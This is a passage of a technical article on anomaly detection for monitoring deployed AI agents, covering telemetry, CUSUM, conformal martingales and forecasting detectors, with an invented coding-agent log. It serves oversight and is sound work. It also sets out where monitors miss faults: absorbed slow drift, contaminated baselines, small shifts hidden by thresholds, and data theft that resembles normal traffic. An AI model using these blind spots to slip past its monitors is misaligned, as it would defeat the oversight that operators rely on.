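# Anomaly detection in dynamic graphs and time series for monitoring deployed AI systems

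## How a running AI system becomes time series and graphs

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ markedly from the rest of a data set, or from an agreed picture of normal behaviour. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and network engineers to find intruders. Its use on deployed AI systems is more recent. A running system emits telemetry (measurements and logs about its own operation). An operator can read that telemetry as time series, which are measurements of one or more quantities in time order, or as a dynamic graph, which is a set of nodes and links that changes over time. A detector scores each point, link or session, and the operator investigates those with the highest scores.

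In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to monitor AI systems after release, even though developers already test them beforehand. Controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use, and a generative model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They sort monitoring into six categories. Anomaly detectors are relevant mainly to three of these: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure delivers a steady service, and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. The open problems they list include logging across scattered infrastructure and detecting drift, a lasting change in the distribution of a system's inputs or outputs.

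### What the system records

Engineers usually sort telemetry into metrics, logs and traces, and most monitoring tools for AI agents keep that division, according to *Agent System Operations* (2026). (An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a file reader or a command line.) A metric is a number that the system reports repeatedly. A log line describes one event. A trace is the ordered record of one agent session, including its tool calls, arguments and responses. It is made up of timed steps called spans.

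Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran five multi-agent applications and collected their traces. Each span held an identifier, a kind (agent activity, model call, tool call and so on), a status, a start time, a duration and the filtered input and output. One run produced tens to a few hundred spans. When agents cooperate, the trace also needs to include the messages between them. The design in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) gives each handoff a sending span and a receiving span. Requests are harder to follow without such a link. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request from agent to agent has to join the logs first.

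Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists events that cover inputs (the length of each prompt), outputs (the length of each response and whether the model refused) and system behaviour (the name of each tool, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and how many bytes went in and out). Counting or averaging these values per minute turns them into time series. Refusals need their own counter because they are returned as successful responses, not errors.

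The records often omit the text of prompts and responses. Claude Code redacts prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the administrator chooses to record them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard for such records that is still in development, makes message content optional and warns that it probably contains personal data. A detector therefore often has only counts, sizes, times and names. If the operator keeps the text, a model can turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The distance of new prompts from older ones can then be tracked as another time series.

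Even full telemetry is weak evidence that an agent's answer is correct. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that conventional monitoring treats a web service as healthy when it returns a success code, but that code doesn't show whether an agent's answer was right. A failure can also appear long after its cause. For example, an outdated memory record at step 3 of a session may not cause a visible failure until step 18.

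### An invented service

Suppose that a company runs a coding-agent service with 1,000,000 sessions a day. The company, its figures and its log are all invented. A session makes 30 tool calls on average, which comes to 30 million calls a day, or about 20,800 a minute. The company has switched on the recording of tool details, so its log names the outside host that a tool contacts. Five lines from it:

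```
1 09:41:02 tool_call session=S401 account=A17 agent=planner-1 tool=read_file   host=none     ok    ms=14    in_bytes=60    out_bytes=3104
2 09:41:05 tool_call session=S401 account=A17 agent=planner-1 tool=shell       host=registry ok    ms=2210  in_bytes=95    out_bytes=880
3 09:41:09 handoff   session=S401 account=A17 agent=planner-1 to=coder-1
4 09:41:38 tool_call session=S577 account=B02 agent=coder-9   tool=shell       host=registry error ms=15020 in_bytes=88    out_bytes=0
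5 09:42:03 tool_call session=S401 account=A17 agent=coder-1   tool=web_request host=filedrop ok    ms=640   in_bytes=51200 out_bytes=212
```

The same lines feed a series of tool calls per minute and a graph of accounts, agents, tools and outside hosts:

| Line | Adds to tool calls per minute | Links in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:41, one call | A17 to planner-1; planner-1 to read_file |
| 2 | 09:41, one call | A17 to planner-1 (again); planner-1 to shell; planner-1 to registry |
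| 3 | nothing | A17 to planner-1 (again); planner-1 to coder-1 |
| 4 | 09:41, one call | B02 to coder-9; coder-9 to shell; coder-9 to registry |
| 5 | 09:42, one call | A17 to coder-1; coder-1 to web_request; coder-1 to filedrop |

These lines alone give a time series of 3, then 1. The graph has ten nodes and eleven distinct links. The two accounts are unrelated, but they are connected in the graph through the shell tool and the package registry that both use.

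The way the series and the graph are built determines what a detector can find. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 300 extra calls in a minute, the service-wide series rises by 1.4%, which ordinary variation would probably hide, but a separate series for that account would show the loop clearly. In the graph, the company lets an account's agents keep their names from one session to the next. If agents got new names each session, every link would be new, because every link in the table above has an agent at one end or both, and a detector could not use a link's newness as a warning.

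### Anomalies in a series

*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents a time series as a table of *N* moments by *C* channels, where a channel is one measured quantity. Each moment has a true label, 1 for anomalous and 0 for normal, and the detector must estimate the labels from the measurements. Most of the literature distinguishes three types of anomaly.

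A point anomaly is a value far outside the usual range, such as 90,000 tool calls in one minute at the invented service. The simplest test computes an expected value *x̂* for that moment and raises an alarm when the observed value *x* differs from it by more than a limit *δ*: |*x* − *x̂*| > *δ*.

A contextual anomaly is a value that lies within the usual range but is abnormal for its context. If the service normally handles 6,000 calls a minute at four on a Sunday morning, then 20,800 at that hour is a contextual anomaly, even though it would be normal on a weekday afternoon. *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (Ekle and Eberle, 2024) gives the example of a burst of login attempts outside business hours. The idea also applies to the order of events in a log. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes an ordinary line about sending mail that is anomalous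 because the mail service has not started yet.

A collective anomaly is a stretch of values that together form an abnormal pattern, though each value may look normal on its own. *COMET* (2026) gives the example of a slow, sustained rise in network traffic caused by covert data theft. Collective anomalies overlap with contextual ones, since both depend on neighbouring values, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that some authors merge the two. Zhong and colleagues use different terms, with "global" for extreme values and "structural" for abnormal trends, shapes and seasonal cycles, but "structural anomaly" has another meaning for graphs.

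Zhong and colleagues also include anomalies in the relationship between channels. At the invented service, tool calls and model tokens normally rise and fall together. If calls double while tokens stay flat, each series may look normal by itself even though the combination is abnormal. *Graph Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Ho, Karami and Armanfard, 2023) surveys detectors that treat each series as a node and the dependence between two series as a link. This is a second way to build a graph from telemetry, with measurements as nodes instead of the accounts, agents, tools and hosts in the table above.

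The length of the counting interval also affects how anomalies and changes appear. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) simulates a series with a brief collective anomaly and an abrupt change, both visible at fine resolution. Merging the data into coarser intervals smooths out the anomaly and makes the abrupt change look gradual.

### Anomalies in a dynamic graph

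There are two common ways to represent a dynamic graph. A snapshot model cuts the record into a sequence of still graphs, one per time interval. An event-stream model processes each link as it arrives, as a triple (*u*, *v*, *t*), meaning that node *u* contacted node *v* at time *t*. If the invented service took one snapshot per hour, all five log lines would fall into a single still graph. Unless the operator stored times on the links, that graph would not show that planner-1 handed over to coder-1 before coder-1 sent 51,200 bytes to filedrop. An event-stream model keeps that order, but it must be updated for every event, tens of millions of times a day.

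The loss can be large. *BAG*, a benchmark for anomaly detection on dynamic graphs by Hua, Qi and colleagues, divides each data set into 20 snapshots for the snapshot models. Its Reddit data has 672,447 links, so the average snapshot combines more than 30,000 of them.

Hua and colleagues also define three types of anomaly. A structural anomaly is a node or link that has no precedent in the graph's history and behaves abnormally. The link from coder-1 to filedrop would be one if no agent of account A17 had ever sent data to such a host. A temporal anomaly is a node or link that used to behave normally but no longer does. For example, agent coder-9 has fetched a few packages a day from the registry for months, but this morning it is sending a thousand requests a minute. A persistent anomaly was abnormal in earlier snapshots and still is.

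The first definition's requirement of abnormal behaviour matters because new links are common. In the UCI message data of the same benchmark, 59,835 links join only 20,296 distinct pairs of nodes, so a detector that raised an alarm at every first contact would flag about a third of all links. Temporal anomalies pose the opposite difficulty, since the two nodes have been linked before and only the timing, volume or content of their link has changed.

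### Scores, thresholds and training

An anomaly score is the number a detector gives to a point, link, node or session; a higher score means a more unusual case. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. To compute the score, the detector compares new data with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. The baseline could be the same minute of the week over the past two months for tool calls per minute, or every link from the last 90 days for the graph. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the service changes, while one that is updated with new data gradually incorporates any persistent behaviour, including faults.

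Detectors also differ in the data they learn from. Training without labels usually relies on anomalies being rare, so that most of the data represents normal behaviour. Training only on normal data requires a period that someone has checked, or at least trusts, to be free of anomalies. Training with full labels requires examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour, and the resulting detector may not catch new kinds of fault.

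For graphs without labels, Hua and colleagues use a fourth method. For every real link, it draws a random pair of nodes that have no link at that time. It then adjusts the scoring function *f* to reduce the penalty max{0, *γ* + *f*(real) − *f*(random)}, which reaches zero once the random pair scores higher than the real link by at least the margin *γ*. The method assumes that most recorded links are normal, but not that the random pairs are true anomalies. The detector learns to recognise implausible partners, which may have little to do with recognising bad behaviour by a familiar partner.

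### Unusual and harmful

Operators want to know whether something is wrong, but an anomaly score only measures how unusual a case is, so relying on it can flag harmless cases and miss real problems.

When the invented service launches a product, tool calls triple within an hour, thousands of new accounts appear, and agents contact hosts that are new to the graph. Nearly every score rises even though nothing is wrong. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a snowstorm causes a jump in a region's electricity use. A better detector does not remove such alarms, because the data are unusual. The operator needs outside knowledge, such as a release calendar, to interpret them.

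Suppose the service's file reader has cut off long files without an error message since the service's first day. Every session in the baseline has this fault, so the detector has no healthy sessions for comparison. It would treat truncated files as normal and flag a sudden repair as an anomaly.

Some harmful events also look ordinary when they occur. Zhang and colleagues injected ten types of fault into their applications and listed the signal that each should leave. A slow tool adds about 15 seconds to a span, and a loop shows up as three or more identical calls. But when a guardrail (a check that should block forbidden requests) fails to block one, the trace records a pass, as it does for every legitimate request. Only someone who reads the request and knows the policy can tell the difference. A corrupted tool response is similarly hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues could verify it against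 a clean run of the same input, but a live service has no such run.

### Counting successes and errors

To judge a detector, someone has to decide which cases are truly anomalous, and in a monitoring setting that usually means cases with a real fault or real misuse behind them. The gap between unusual and harmful then turns up in the counts, as false alarms and as misses. Suppose that reviewers at the invented service label 10,000 sessions by hand and compare their verdicts with the detector's alarms:

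| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly anomalous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

In an example with 10,000 cases, 100 are truly anomalous, and a detector raises an alarm for 80 of them and for 99 of the 9,900 normal cases. The base rate, which is the share of cases that are truly anomalous, is 1%. Recall, the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, is 1%. Precision, the share of alarms that are true anomalies, is 80 of 179, or about 45%. Precision falls when anomalies become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

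All the measures in the last paragraph except the base rate depend on the threshold. Benchmark papers mostly report two others, which summarise the scores over every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random scores give 0.5. The table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one anomaly and one normal session. In 80 × 9,801 of them, or 79.2%, the anomaly is above the threshold and the normal session below it, so the anomaly certainly scores higher. In 20 × 99 of them, or 0.2%, the reverse is true. AUROC therefore lies between 0.792 and 0.998, and calculating it exactly requires the individual scores.

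AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which the evaluator traces by lowering the threshold from the highest score. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so the chance level depends on the data set. It is 0.01 for the 10,000 sessions above and 0.0005 for the Reddit data of Hua and colleagues, where 0.05% of cases are anomalous. An AUPRC of 0.05 would be five times chance on the first and a hundred times chance on the second.

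## What theory can guarantee about detecting a change

Recall and precision treat every session as a separate case. On a live series, the operator also cares how soon an alarm follows a fault, and a threshold that gives faster alarms also gives more false ones. Statisticians have worked out how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms. Most of their results assume that normal data behave the same way over time, which live telemetry rarely does.

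### CUSUM

The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page published in 1954. Suppose that the measurements are independent of one another, that they follow a probability density *f*₀ in normal operation, and that from some unknown moment they follow another density *f*₁. For each measurement *x* the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(*x*) = log [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)],

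which is positive if *x* is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable in normal operation.

For tool calls per minute at the invented coding-agent service, let *x* be the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of random variation). Suppose *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 in normal operation, and the operator wants to catch a fault that raises the mean to 1. The two densities are proportional to exp(−*x*²/2) and exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2), so ℓ(*x*) = *x*²/2 − (*x* − 1)²/2 = *x* − 0.5.

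One minute is weak evidence, so CUSUM adds the ratios up. A plain sum would not work, because it falls by 0.5 a minute on average while nothing is wrong. After a quiet week it would stand near −5,000, and a fault would need another week just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM therefore resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative:

*W*ₙ = max{0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)}, with *W*₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off when *W*ₙ reaches a threshold *b*. Five invented minutes show the reset at work:

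| Minute | *x* | ℓ(*x*) | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates the effect of the threshold *b* with a simulation. The mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot. With *b* = 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. With *b* = 1, it would come sooner, but this lower threshold produces a false alarm at observation 112.

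### The shortest possible delay

Theorists compare detectors by fixing the average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and finding which detector has the shortest delay. The delay depends on when the change happens and on what the data looked like just before it. Lorden (1971) took the worst case over both and proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. Moustakides (1986) strengthened this result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any chosen average run length, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates. The exact result requires a slight change in where the rule applies the reset. Both proofs require independent measurements, an abrupt change, and full knowledge of *f*₀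 and *f*₁.

The best achievable delay has a simple approximation:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / *D*.

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *f*₁ from *f*₀. It equals the average of ℓ(*x*) after the change, so it measures how much evidence each new observation adds. A threshold of log(average run length) keeps false alarms rare enough. After the change, the sum rises by an average of *D* per observation, so the detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by *D*. Xie and colleagues also report a proof by Lai that, when false alarms are rare, no detector can achieve a shorter delay, to a first approximation.

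For a bell curve whose mean moves by *μ* standard deviations, *D* = *μ*²/2. Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations, or about one a week for a series with one value a minute. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and dividing it by *D* gives the approximate delay. A shift of one standard deviation has *D* = 0.5 and takes about 18 observations to detect. A shift a tenth that size has *D* = 0.005 and takes about 1,840 observations, a hundred times as many, or nearly 31 hours. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 minutes to the delay for the larger shift. No algorithm can remove this limit using the same data, so to detect a small shift sooner, the operator would have to find a measurement that the fault moves further.

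In practice nobody knows *f*₁. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) raises this as an objection to CUSUM and its relatives, and the example above shows the problem. The detector in that example adds *x* − 0.5 each minute. If the real fault raises the mean by only 0.1, the sum still falls by 0.4 a minute on average, so only random fluctuations can trigger an alarm. In general, the sum in a CUSUM built for a shift of *μ* rises on average only if the real shift is larger than *μ*/2.

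### Guarantees without a known distribution

Conformal p-values avoid the need to know *f*₀. Any anomaly detector can supply the scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside *n* normal cases that the detector has not trained on and compare each new case with them:

*p* = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

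If four of 999 reference sessions score at least as high as the new session, *p* = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the new session comes from the same distribution as the reference sessions, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that *p* is 0.005 or lower is at most 0.005. This guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but it doesn't prevent a poor detector from giving real anomalies ordinary p-values.

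The guarantee also averages over all the reference sets that an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one, and if it is an unlucky draw, the false positive rate can stay too high for as long as that set is in use. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for the operator's particular set with a probability the operator chooses, but detection based on them sometimes misses more anomalies.

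Monitoring adds a further problem because the operator checks the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary statistical bound that should err 10% of the time. It met that rate when they checked it once. When they rechecked it as data came in, up to 1,000 points, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Two-sample tests, which compare a recent batch of model outputs with an older one, have the same problem if an operator repeats them without correction.

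A test martingale solves this by turning the monitoring into a game. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Her betting function *h* must average to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and after each p-value her money is multiplied by *h*(*p*). With *h*(*p*) = 1.5 − *p*, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, as they should be in normal operation, every bet is fair, so she can't expect to get richer. Ville's inequality limits her luck:

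P(her money ever reaches *c* times the stake) ≤ 1/*c*.

An alarm set at *c* = 100 thus has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger it.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews martingales that use conformal p-values. These martingales need exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. They also need p-values computed by ranking each observation among all those so far, which makes the p-values independent. If many new cases are instead compared with one fixed reference set, their p-values are slightly correlated, and the effect of this correlation accumulates. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new cases as reference cases, Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool p-values, raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of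 5%.

For a long time, these martingales were slow to detect changes. In normal operation the gambler above typically loses about 4.5% of her money per observation. After 1,000 normal observations she has around 10⁻²⁰ of her stake left, and would need about 134 p-values of 0.05 in a row to reach 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period. They instead start a new gambler at every observation and combine the winnings, weighted to keep the total chance of a false alarm bounded. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted version detected the change up to about 350 times faster, with the largest gain when the change came late.

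With other weights, the same method bounds the average run length instead. An operator who runs a service for years will probably prefer this, because a detector that must almost never raise a false alarm over an endless stream has to be very conservative. But an average can hide early false alarms. A detector that goes off falsely after one minute half the time and after 20,000 minutes otherwise has an average run length of about 10,000 minutes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore add a limit on early alarms: the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m* divided by the guaranteed run length. The delay of their method approaches log(average run length)/*D*, the same as CUSUM's, without knowledge of either distribution. This result describes the limit of very late changes and requires independent observations.

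### Harmful changes and harmless ones

A martingale for exchangeability reacts to any change in the data, including one caused by a product launch. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using such martingales to signal that a model needs retraining. In its experiments, the martingale grew fastest for the model that lost the most accuracy, which suggests that the signal partly tracks harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that many shifts leave a model's accuracy intact, so they test for harm directly.

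Their method needs a loss, a number between fixed limits that measures how wrong each answer was, such as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. It uses a labelled sample taken before release to compute an upper bound *U* on the model's true average loss. It then uses labelled live cases to compute a lower bound *L* on the average loss since monitoring began, with a formula that stays valid however often the bound is rechecked. It raises an alarm when *L* > *U* + *ε*, where *ε* is the deterioration the operator will tolerate. If the cases are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance, however the live data drift.

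When Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only shifting the digit consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance of 10 percentage points. To a human eye, this was arguably the mildest corruption, and a detector of unusual-looking images could easily have given the others higher scores.

The test needs labels. They can arrive late, but someone at the coding-agent service has to establish whether the code was right in a fair sample of sessions, not just in those that customers complain about. The test also reacts slowly because it averages errors since the start. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 90 days and then jumps to 25%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average takes another 30 days to reach 10%, and the test should not raise an alarm before then. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a version that avoids this delay by starting a new test at every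 observation, but it takes much more computation. A newer method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average loss since the start, so it has the same problem.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to keep conformal martingales from raising alarms over harmless shifts. WATCH runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors, which requires labels. When the input martingale rises, WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the reference cases to match. If beginners now account for 20% of sessions instead of 10%, each beginner's session in the reference set gets a weight of 2 (20/10), and every other session gets about 0.89 (80/90). If the model is as accurate as before on each kind of input, the reweighted p-values stay evenly spread and no alarm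 follows. An alarm means either that the link between inputs and correct answers has changed, or that the new inputs are too far from the old ones for reweighting to help. The input martingale helps to distinguish the two, since it should stay low if only the link has changed.

On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift, the standard martingale raised needless alarms and WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful changes in the link between inputs and answers, using the same false-alarm limit of 1%. WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 observations on the medical data, compared with 537 for the other test. The delays were 190 and 603 on bike-sharing data, and 173 and 803 on superconductor data. The advantage shrinks when both methods bound the average run length instead, and on the bike-sharing data it disappears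 (156 and 154). An unweighted martingale was also about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces needless alarms but does not speed up detection. All these experiments used tabular or image data, with neural networks far smaller than a language model.

Prinster and colleagues also corrected their main theorem. Early versions of the paper left out the condition that the next observation may depend on which values have occurred so far, but not on their order. A counterexample with three observations showed that the theorem fails without this condition. The correction does not change the experiments, but it matters for telemetry, where the order of observations usually carries information.

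### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector can keep its promised false positive rate and still be useless. Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose that 100 of the service's 1,000,000 daily sessions are bad, and a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. Perfect recall would add only ten true alarms and barely change that fraction. For half the alarms to be true, the detector must raise only 90 false ones, which requires a false positive rate *f* of 90/999,900, or about 0.009%. The table keeps recall at 0.9 throughout, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally misses more bad sessions.

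| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be true even with perfect recall, and 58% with a recall of 0.7. He doubted that any detector of his day could reach a false positive rate that low, and he expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. He admits that his figures were assumptions, but the conclusion depends only on intrusions being rare.

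The alarm limit also determines how much normal data an operator needs. A conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of reference sessions, so a limit of 0.009% requires about 11,100 of them. With that many, a session raises an alarm only if it scores higher than every reference session.

Operators can also set the limit from the day's data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's *m* p-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*. It then flags the *k* cases with the smallest p-values, and the expected share of false alarms among them is at most *q*. With *q* = 0.5, *m* = 1,000,000 and *k* = 180, the limit is 0.00009, the same 0.009% as before. Bates and colleagues prove that this bound holds for conformal p-values even though they all share one reference set, again on average over reference sets.

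### What breaks the guarantees

Daily cycles make data non-exchangeable. A martingale on the service's raw call counts will correctly detect a difference between nights and afternoons, which the operator already knows about. Subtracting a forecast for each minute of the week helps, but the guarantee then depends on the forecast. A forecast that is too low by a tenth of a standard deviation has the same effect on CUSUM as a real shift of that size. With this error, a detector tuned to such shifts would raise a false alarm after about 1,840 minutes on average, instead of the guaranteed 10,000.

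Successive measurements are also rarely independent. In an extreme case, a counter refreshes every ten minutes but the log records it every minute, so CUSUM counts each value ten times. A value 1.5 standard deviations above the mean adds 1 each time, and the ten repeats are enough to push the sum past the threshold of 9.21. About one value in 15 is that high by chance, so false alarms come at least once every two and a half hours on average, instead of once a week. Real dependence is milder, but it also makes false alarms more frequent when busy minutes follow busy minutes. Xie and colleagues list dependence and changing behaviour among the main challenges to the classical theory.

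False alarms increase with the number of series. If the service runs a separate CUSUM for each of 1,000 accounts, and each has one false alarm per 10,000 minutes, the operator gets 144 a day. The same problem affects graph detectors such as MIDAS, whose false-alarm bound covers only a single test of a single link. To restore a rate of one false alarm a week across all accounts, each series must have only one per 10 million minutes. If the measurements are independent, this raises the threshold from 9.2 to 16.1. The added delay is fairly small for a shift of one standard deviation, from 18 minutes to 32, but for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation the delay grows from 31 hours to 54.

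A contaminated baseline mostly causes missed anomalies. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses reference sets that contain some outliers and proposes a way to remove most of them. Contamination is a serious problem for rare faults because they require a strict alarm limit. If one session in 10,000 is bad, an unchecked reference set of 11,100 sessions contains at least one bad session about two times in three. At a limit of 0.009%, one bad reference session is enough to prevent an alarm for any new session that scores no higher. But cleaning can also remove unusual legitimate sessions, which makes similar ones look like anomalies later.

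A baseline that keeps updating can absorb slow drift. Suppose that each day the new baseline is 90% of the old one plus 10% of today's value, and that the refusal rate rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The gap between the refusal rate and the baseline settles at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 standard deviations. After a year the refusal rate has moved by 3.65 standard deviations, but apart from noise, no daily comparison has shown a gap of more than 0.1. Conformal martingales that rank each observation among all earlier ones have a related weakness. If behaviour changes after 1,000 sessions and the detector has not reacted by session 100,000, 99% of its comparison data come from after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove an impossibility result for this situation, so they study only changes that come ever later in the stream. A fixed baseline, like the pre-release sample of Podkopaev and Ramdas,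 does not absorb drift, though without labels it becomes outdated.

### Learning from normal data alone

All of these guarantees limit false alarms. Guaranteeing that a detector will catch anomalies is much harder, because an operator usually has plenty of normal data but no examples of future faults. Fang, Li and colleagues examine whether any algorithm can learn from normal data alone to recognise inputs from a different distribution (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022). They call the task learnable if, for all normal and abnormal distributions, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error of any rule available to it as the amount of normal data grows.

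Without further assumptions, normal data alone cannot guarantee that a detector will find the best rule in any set that offers a real choice. The difficulty arises where normal and abnormal inputs overlap. At the coding-agent service, a customer making a backup and a thief stealing code may both send 51,200 bytes to the same outside host. A rule that accepts every session raises no false alarms, and a rule that flags every session misses no thefts, but no rule can achieve both when the records are identical. The best compromise depends on how common the thieves are and what they do, and the normal data contain no information about either.

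Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility that holds even without overlap. It applies to repertoires of limited complexity that can flag any given input and can also accept infinitely many inputs as normal. Their positive results need stronger conditions. For instance, when there is no overlap, a standard kind of neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and recommend different algorithms for different settings. An operator would therefore have to decide which kinds of fault matter and choose measurements that distinguish those faults from normal work.

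Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. They relax the definition so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, with no single bound for all cases. Several of the negative results then become positive, and for each of those they give an algorithm and estimate how much data it needs. They also note that such detection works reasonably well in practice. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which concern success against every possible kind of anomaly, while a practical test includes only some.

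## How time series detectors work and where each fails

If no algorithm can catch every kind of fault, an operator needs to know which faults each detector tends to miss. Time series detectors differ mainly in what they compare a new value with. Some compare it with a prediction, some with the most similar stretch of the record, and others with the density of past data or a compressed copy of the input.

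### Forecasting

A forecasting detector predicts the next value from earlier ones and scores the size of its error:

score = |*x* − *x̂*| / *s*,

where *x* is the observed value, *x̂* is the prediction and *s* is the typical size of the error in normal operation. The prediction can be as simple as the average for that minute of the week, or it can come from a neural network.

Suppose account A17 at the invented coding-agent service averages 120 tool calls a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector always predicts 120. In one minute the account makes 155 calls. The score is 35/10 = 3.5, so a detector with a threshold of three standard deviations raises an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy account crosses that threshold in either direction in 0.27% of minutes.

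A false alarm rate of 0.27% is far too high for a large service. If the company watches 500 such series and checks each one every minute, it makes 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 checks a day. At 0.27%, that gives about 1,940 false alarms a day, even if the data are perfectly normal. The average is the same if the series rise and fall together, but the alarms then arrive in clusters. To average one false alarm a day, the company would need a threshold of about 4.8 standard deviations. A17 would then have to reach about 168 calls to raise an alarm, so the 155 calls would go unnoticed.

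Averaging the errors over several minutes is a common remedy. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, smooth their scores this way because forecasters often miss abrupt changes that are normal. If the errors are independent, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation from 10 calls to 4.5. One minute at 155 calls then moves the average by only 7, which is unremarkable. A sustained increase of 15 calls a minute, too small for the original threshold, is now 3.4 standard deviations from normal. As with CUSUM, the operator catches smaller lasting faults but misses some brief ones.

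Detectors that forecast from recent values adapt to any fault that lasts. Suppose the detector predicts the average of the past hour, and a stuck agent keeps A17 at 155 calls. Every faulty minute raises the prediction, so after nine minutes the score falls below 3 even though the agent is still stuck. If the fault lasts an hour, the prediction reaches 155, and the return to 120 triggers another alarm. Predicting from the same minute in earlier weeks avoids this for short faults, but then ordinary growth in traffic looks abnormal.

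### Distance to the nearest match

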